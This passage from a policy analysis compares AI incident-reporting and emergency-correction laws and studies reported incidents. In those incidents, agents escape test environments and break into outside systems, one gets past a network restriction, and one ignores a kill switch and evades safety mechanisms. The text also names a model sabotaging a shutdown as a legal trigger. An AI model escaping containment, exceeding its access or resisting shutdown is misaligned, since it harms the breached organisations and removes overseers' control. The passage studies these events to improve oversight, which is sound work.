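| New York RAISE Act, as amended | Law, effective January 2027 | 72 hours | The developer's own framework | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
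| EU AI Act | Law | Without undue delay | The European Commission can require a developer to reduce a risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall a model | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| EU code of practice | Voluntary | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | None beyond the Act | None of its own |
| FRONTIER Act, incident reports | Pending bill | 72 hours; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | None from the report itself | $1 million per violation per day |
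| FRONTIER Act, emergency orders | Pending bill | Not applicable | The Commerce Secretary can suspend or restrict a model for 45 days, then for renewable periods of up to 90 | $10 million per violation per day; up to ten years in prison for wilful violations |

The penalties differ more than the deadlines. A developer that filed a FRONTIER report ten days late would risk a penalty of up to $10 million. For a developer with a worldwide turnover of $20 billion, the maximum European penalty would be $600 million.

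The EU code has the most detailed timetable. Companies that sign it promise a first report within two days if their model was involved in a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure. The deadline is five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and 15 for other serious harm. Companies then send updates at least every four weeks, and a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident. The reports should cover the chain of events, an analysis of the root cause and the company's response. Device makers have to document similar things, but signing the code is voluntary.

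American reports contain less. Under SB 53, the developer must give the incident's date, a short description, why it qualifies as a critical safety incident and whether it involved internal use of the model. The FRONTIER Act would require much the same information unless regulators added to the list. Neither requires the developer to identify a cause or propose a remedy.

Another pending bill would require developers to report earlier, when they discover a dangerous capability. Gladewater Mirror's *Moran introduces AI Incident Reporting Act to keep tabs on artificial intelligence* explains that developers would have seven days to report findings such as a capability that could enable attacks on critical infrastructure. For the most serious reports, the Commerce Department would have to notify congressional leaders within 48 hours. Officials would learn about such a model before an attacker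 used it, but the bill, as the article describes it, gives them no power to make the developer change the model.

In California, the Office of Emergency Services must review each developer's report and may pass it to the legislature, the governor or the federal government. The reports are exempt from the state's public records law, and the public gets an anonymised summary once a year, starting in January 2027. The statute doesn't require the office to investigate the cause or order a repair. The duty to correct comes from a large developer's own framework, which must describe how the developer responds to critical safety incidents. A court could enforce very little of a promise such as "we will investigate and take appropriate action".

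### Powers to order a correction

The European Union has the strongest such power now in force. If an evaluation raises a serious and substantiated concern about systemic risk, the Commission can require the developer to reduce that risk. It can first hold a structured dialogue with the developer and turn any commitments the developer offers into binding ones. A developer that ignores the Commission's demands faces the fines in the table. The Commission can therefore require a specific repair while leaving the model on the market, which is often the appropriate response to an incident.

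The FRONTIER Act would instead let the Commerce Secretary suspend or restrict a model's development, deployment or internal use if it posed an imminent catastrophic risk. The Secretary would normally have to give the developer notice and a chance to fix the problem first, but could skip this if the danger was too close. A provisional order would then run as follows:

- On day 0, the order takes effect when the developer receives it.
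- On day 10, the developer's time to ask for a hearing runs out.
- By day 40, the Secretary must have decided, if the developer asked on day 10.
- On day 45, the order lapses unless the Secretary has replaced it with a final one.
- By day 135, the final order lapses too, unless the Secretary renews it on new findings.

The Secretary couldn't issue the final order until after ruling on the hearing, and would then have no more than seven days before the provisional order lapsed. If the developer asked for the hearing on the last possible day and the Secretary took the full 30 days to decide, only five days would remain. The bill also bars a second provisional order on the same facts, so if the department didn't issue the final order in time, the developer could put the model back into use.

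If a correction could remove the danger, the order must describe it. The developer wouldn't have to make the correction, because it could leave the model switched off. But the Secretary could make a restriction depend on whether particular safeguards were in place, and would have to lift the order once its conditions were met. A developer that wanted its model back would, in effect, have to repair it. The restriction could also apply only to certain users or purposes, so officials could end public access to a model while letting vetted defenders keep using it.

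The bill also covers step six. It would let the Commerce Department order an extra assessment of whether a very large developer had carried out its verifier's recommendations. Smaller developers have no licensed verifier, so nobody outside those companies would routinely check their repairs.

The bill's main omission is what the government can do when a danger warrants more than a recommendation but is not an imminent catastrophe, which it leaves to later regulations. Fathom (2026), a non-profit that promotes independent verification and supports the bill, wants the government to have a fuller range of tools to make companies close gaps earlier. The FDA's power to order repairs for lesser dangers is a precedent for such tools.

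The November revision may not fill the gap. Lau and colleagues, citing Politico, write that it would expand incident reporting and add disclosure and audit rules for AI systems that help build new models, but they don't mention a new power to order corrections. After the Hugging Face breach, Rep. Suhas Subramanyam pressed for a more specific addition, language on containing AI systems, according to *Lawmaker pushes for AI containment language in FRONTIER Act* (Kelley, 2026).

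The SAFE AI Act goes further in one respect. According to the November announcement from Rep. Sara Jacobs's office, the bill would include incident reporting, civil penalties and "targeted emergency authority" to stop models that pose a serious and immediate danger. The bill's binding safety standards would probably put more pressure on developers to correct a model than the emergency authority would, because leaving a known fault in place could violate a standard long before there was an emergency.

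The AI Kill Switch Act comes closest to listing corrective actions. Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced it on July 23, days after OpenAI disclosed its part in the Hugging Face breach, according to Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *House lawmakers introduce bipartisan AI 'kill switch' bill following OpenAI cyber incident* (2026). According to Anadolu Agency's *What is the US AI Kill Switch Act*, large developers would have to preserve the technical ability to block accounts, reduce computing power, disable single capabilities or shut a model down, and might also have to move dependent services to an earlier version.

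The Department of Homeland Security could order these measures in proportion to the danger. One trigger is unintended behaviour by an AI system that causes at least ten deaths or $100 million in economic damage, a tenth of the billion-dollar figure in the FRONTIER Act. Other triggers require no damage, such as a model sabotaging an instruction to shut down. The developer would have to preserve its records, notify affected users where possible and confirm that it had complied, and officials could then inspect. This covers containment, notification and part of the final check, but an order could end after the model is switched off without anyone having found the cause.

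Anthropic's draft bill would make government intervention harder. The Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal judge in Washington to halt a model, and no other agency could suspend one, according to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026). Requiring a judge's approval is a useful check on officials who might misuse the power, but it could take too long during a fast attack. Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic proposes federal AI safety law to Congress* reports that Charlie Bullock of LawAI called the draft "pretty reasonable" but weaker than the FRONTIER Act.

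Anthropic recently experienced such an intervention when it halted access to two of its models on June 12, 2026, because of restrictions under US export controls. According to The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?*, the government lifted the restrictions on June 30 and access returned the next day. The 19-day interruption shows that a developer can withdraw a hosted model and later restore it. It also shows that the government already has some power over access to models, under a law that Congress didn't write to correct faults in AI.

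### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI agents escaped their test environment during a cybersecurity test and broke into Hugging Face's systems. OpenAI was using the models internally, so there was no product to recall, but every other step of the sequence applied.

| Step | What OpenAI did | How timely it was |
|---|---|---|
| Detect | On July 20, concluded that its agents had probably carried out the attack | Late: the attack began on July 11, and Hugging Face made it public on July 16 |
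| Contain | Moved to contain the agents once it had identified them | Late, since the attack had ended on July 13 |
| Notify | Disclosed its part by July 23 | Prompt, once it knew |
| Find the cause | Published a technical report on August 26, when METR and Redwood Research also published reviews | About six weeks after the attack |
| Correct | Paused some training for two weeks and its largest planned run until August 28 | Within seven weeks |
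| Prevent a recurrence | Tightened its controls, but had another incident on September 20 | Unsuccessful |

Detection was the weakest step. The victim noticed the break-in and announced it before OpenAI knew its own agents were responsible. A reporting deadline doesn't speed up detection, because the reporting period starts only when the developer has learned enough to believe an incident has happened. OpenAI disclosed its part within the 72 hours the FRONTIER Act would allow, but this was still a week or more after the attack ended.

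SB 53 probably didn't require a report of the incident. Nobody was hurt, so the clause on loss of control doesn't apply. The clause on deception might apply if the agents deceived OpenAI in a way that showed materially greater catastrophic risk. The incident would very likely have been reportable under the FRONTIER Act's wider definition.

The immediate cause was that the test agents lacked the safeguards OpenAI used on released models. A device investigator would then ask why. If staff had assumed that a test environment needed less protection, they could have made the same assumption about other tests and training runs, and extending the safeguards to only one kind of test would leave those exposed.

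On September 20, an agent in a training run got around a network restriction and contacted an outside chatbot. This was far less harmful than the July break-in, and OpenAI stopped the run. By September 25, OpenAI had reported the incident and said it would pause all other training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models until it was confident in additional safeguards. The Associated Press connected the pause with other incidents, in which OpenAI's agents had probed US government sites over the summer. OpenAI didn't disclose those until September.

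The second response was faster and broader than the first. But in both July and September, an agent reached an outside system that its developer had meant to keep it away from. The routes differed, so the earlier fix may have worked on the weakness it addressed. By the standard of a device investigation, though, the company had not prevented the general failure from recurring.

The timing also shows how hard it is to check a remedy. OpenAI restarted its largest run on August 28, 23 days before the new incident. If such incidents happened at random about once a month and the August measures had changed nothing, the chance of going 23 days without one would still have been about 46%. That chance would fall to 5% only after three months. A developer that wants to resume work sooner needs other evidence, such as the results of deliberate attempts to make its agents break out under the new controls.

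OpenAI later shelved the October release of another model, GPT-6.1 Astra, after it did not reliably stay within its authorised limits in internal tests. This is a better sign than either pause, because the company found the fault and acted on it before the public had access.

Containment tools can fail. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's proposed AI safety bill* mentions an OpenAI agent that didn't respond to a kill switch, got past several other safety mechanisms and had to be stopped by hand. The article gives few details, but the case is a reason to test shutdown controls against a model that is trying to keep working. A law that only required such controls to exist would not ensure that they work.

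### Anthropic's evaluations and the Medicare portal

Anthropic disclosed on July 30 that its models had broken into three real organisations during misconfigured cybersecurity evaluations. The earliest incident was in April. Anthropic's review covered 141,006 evaluation runs.

Reviewing old logs is like a device maker checking whether a newly discovered fault explains earlier complaints. The review was sound but came late for the affected organisations, at least one of which had been broken into about three months or more before the disclosure. Anthropic also paused some higher-risk training for several weeks and stopped its external cyber evaluations.

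If each break-in came from a single run, the failure rate in the review was roughly 1 in 47,000 runs. At that rate, even a validation study of 30,000 runs would have had about a 53% chance of missing the problem, so developers also need to monitor what their models do after release.

On September 9, Anthropic disclosed a fourth incident. If it happened after the first review, the correction hadn't prevented a recurrence. Otherwise, the review missed it or didn't cover it, and the search for earlier cases was incomplete.

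In another case, an AI developer's agent gained access to a portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, and Australia learned of it only after a delay. The American reporting rules would do little to prevent such a delay. Under SB 53 and the FRONTIER Act, developers report to state or federal officials, and to law enforcement if someone is in imminent danger. Neither law requires a developer to tell a foreign government or the organisation whose system its model entered.

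That is a serious omission, because the victim has the most to do. It may need to replace passwords, look for altered records and tell patients or customers. It can also supply evidence that the developer lacks, such as records of what the intruder did after the developer's logs end. A duty to warn identifiable victims within a day or two of confirming an intrusion would be a light burden compared with most of the duties in the pending bills. The developer could send the warning before it understood the cause and add details later.

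### Open weights, fast attacks and rival models

A recall depends on knowing where the product went, and the developer of an open-weight model has no list of everyone who has a copy. The developer can take down its download page, ask other websites to do the same and warn likely targets. It can also release a safer version, but an attacker has no reason to switch to it.

Legal powers don't solve the problem of downloaded copies. The AI Act defines the recall of an AI system to include disabling its use, but a developer can't disable copies on other people's computers. A FRONTIER emergency order would bind the developer, its affiliates and successors, and anyone who knowingly acted in concert with them. The order would cover modified versions of the model, but it wouldn't bind a criminal who had downloaded the model independently. The Kill Switch Act applies to companies that operate a model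 or offer it as a service, so it wouldn't reach independent copies either. For open weights, nearly all the protection has to come from the decision whether to release them.

Attackers can cause harm even with a hosted model before anyone reacts. A 72-hour reporting period is long enough for thirteen consecutive runs as fast as GPT-6.2 Astra's best on AISI's hardest cyber range. If an attacker used the model to write self-spreading malware, suspending the attacker's account after the malware's release wouldn't stop it from spreading.

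For this reason, some containment has to be automatic. A monitor can pause a suspicious session within seconds, and staff can review the pause afterwards. These pauses will sometimes interrupt legitimate work, including a defender's response to an attack. A developer could reduce the disruption by giving vetted defenders a quick way to appeal and by limiting automatic pauses to actions that would be hard to undo.

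Competition also limits correction. If one company withdraws a model, attackers may switch to a rival's model with similar abilities or wait a few months for an open-weight equivalent. An emergency order against one developer wouldn't cover a competitor's independently built model, so the Commerce Secretary would need separate findings and a separate order. A company that responsibly withdrew its model would also lose customers to a rival that kept its own available.

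This objection is strongest when the fault is the model's general ability, which rivals will eventually match, and much weaker when the fault is specific to one company, such as a broken filter, leaked weights or a badly isolated test. Repairing a company-specific fault removes a danger that a competitor's model wouldn't necessarily recreate. The three break-ins that Anthropic disclosed in July came from this kind of fault, incorrectly configured tests.

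### How correction buys time for defenders

Even a temporary correction can prevent harm if defenders use the time. Suppose a model can exploit a set of newly discovered flaws, and its developer restricts it for four months before a rival offers the same ability. If owners patch half of the remaining vulnerable systems each month, only about 6% will still be exposed when the rival appears. If they patch half each year, as might happen with equipment that is hard to shut down, about 79% will be. (Both rates are invented.)

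So the same four months could nearly eliminate the danger for browsers and cloud services but do little for power plants. Operators that patch slowly would do better to spend the time on measures that don't depend on a patch, such as disconnecting control equipment from the internet, replacing shared passwords and practising manual operation.

Defenders will also find and fix more of the flaws in that time if the developer lets those it has vetted keep using the model.

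Software makers need to know that they have limited time to fix the flaw. If a developer restricted a model but waited three weeks to finish its investigation before telling them, they would lose most of a month. The developer could instead tell the affected makers privately on the first day and publish the details once a patch was available.
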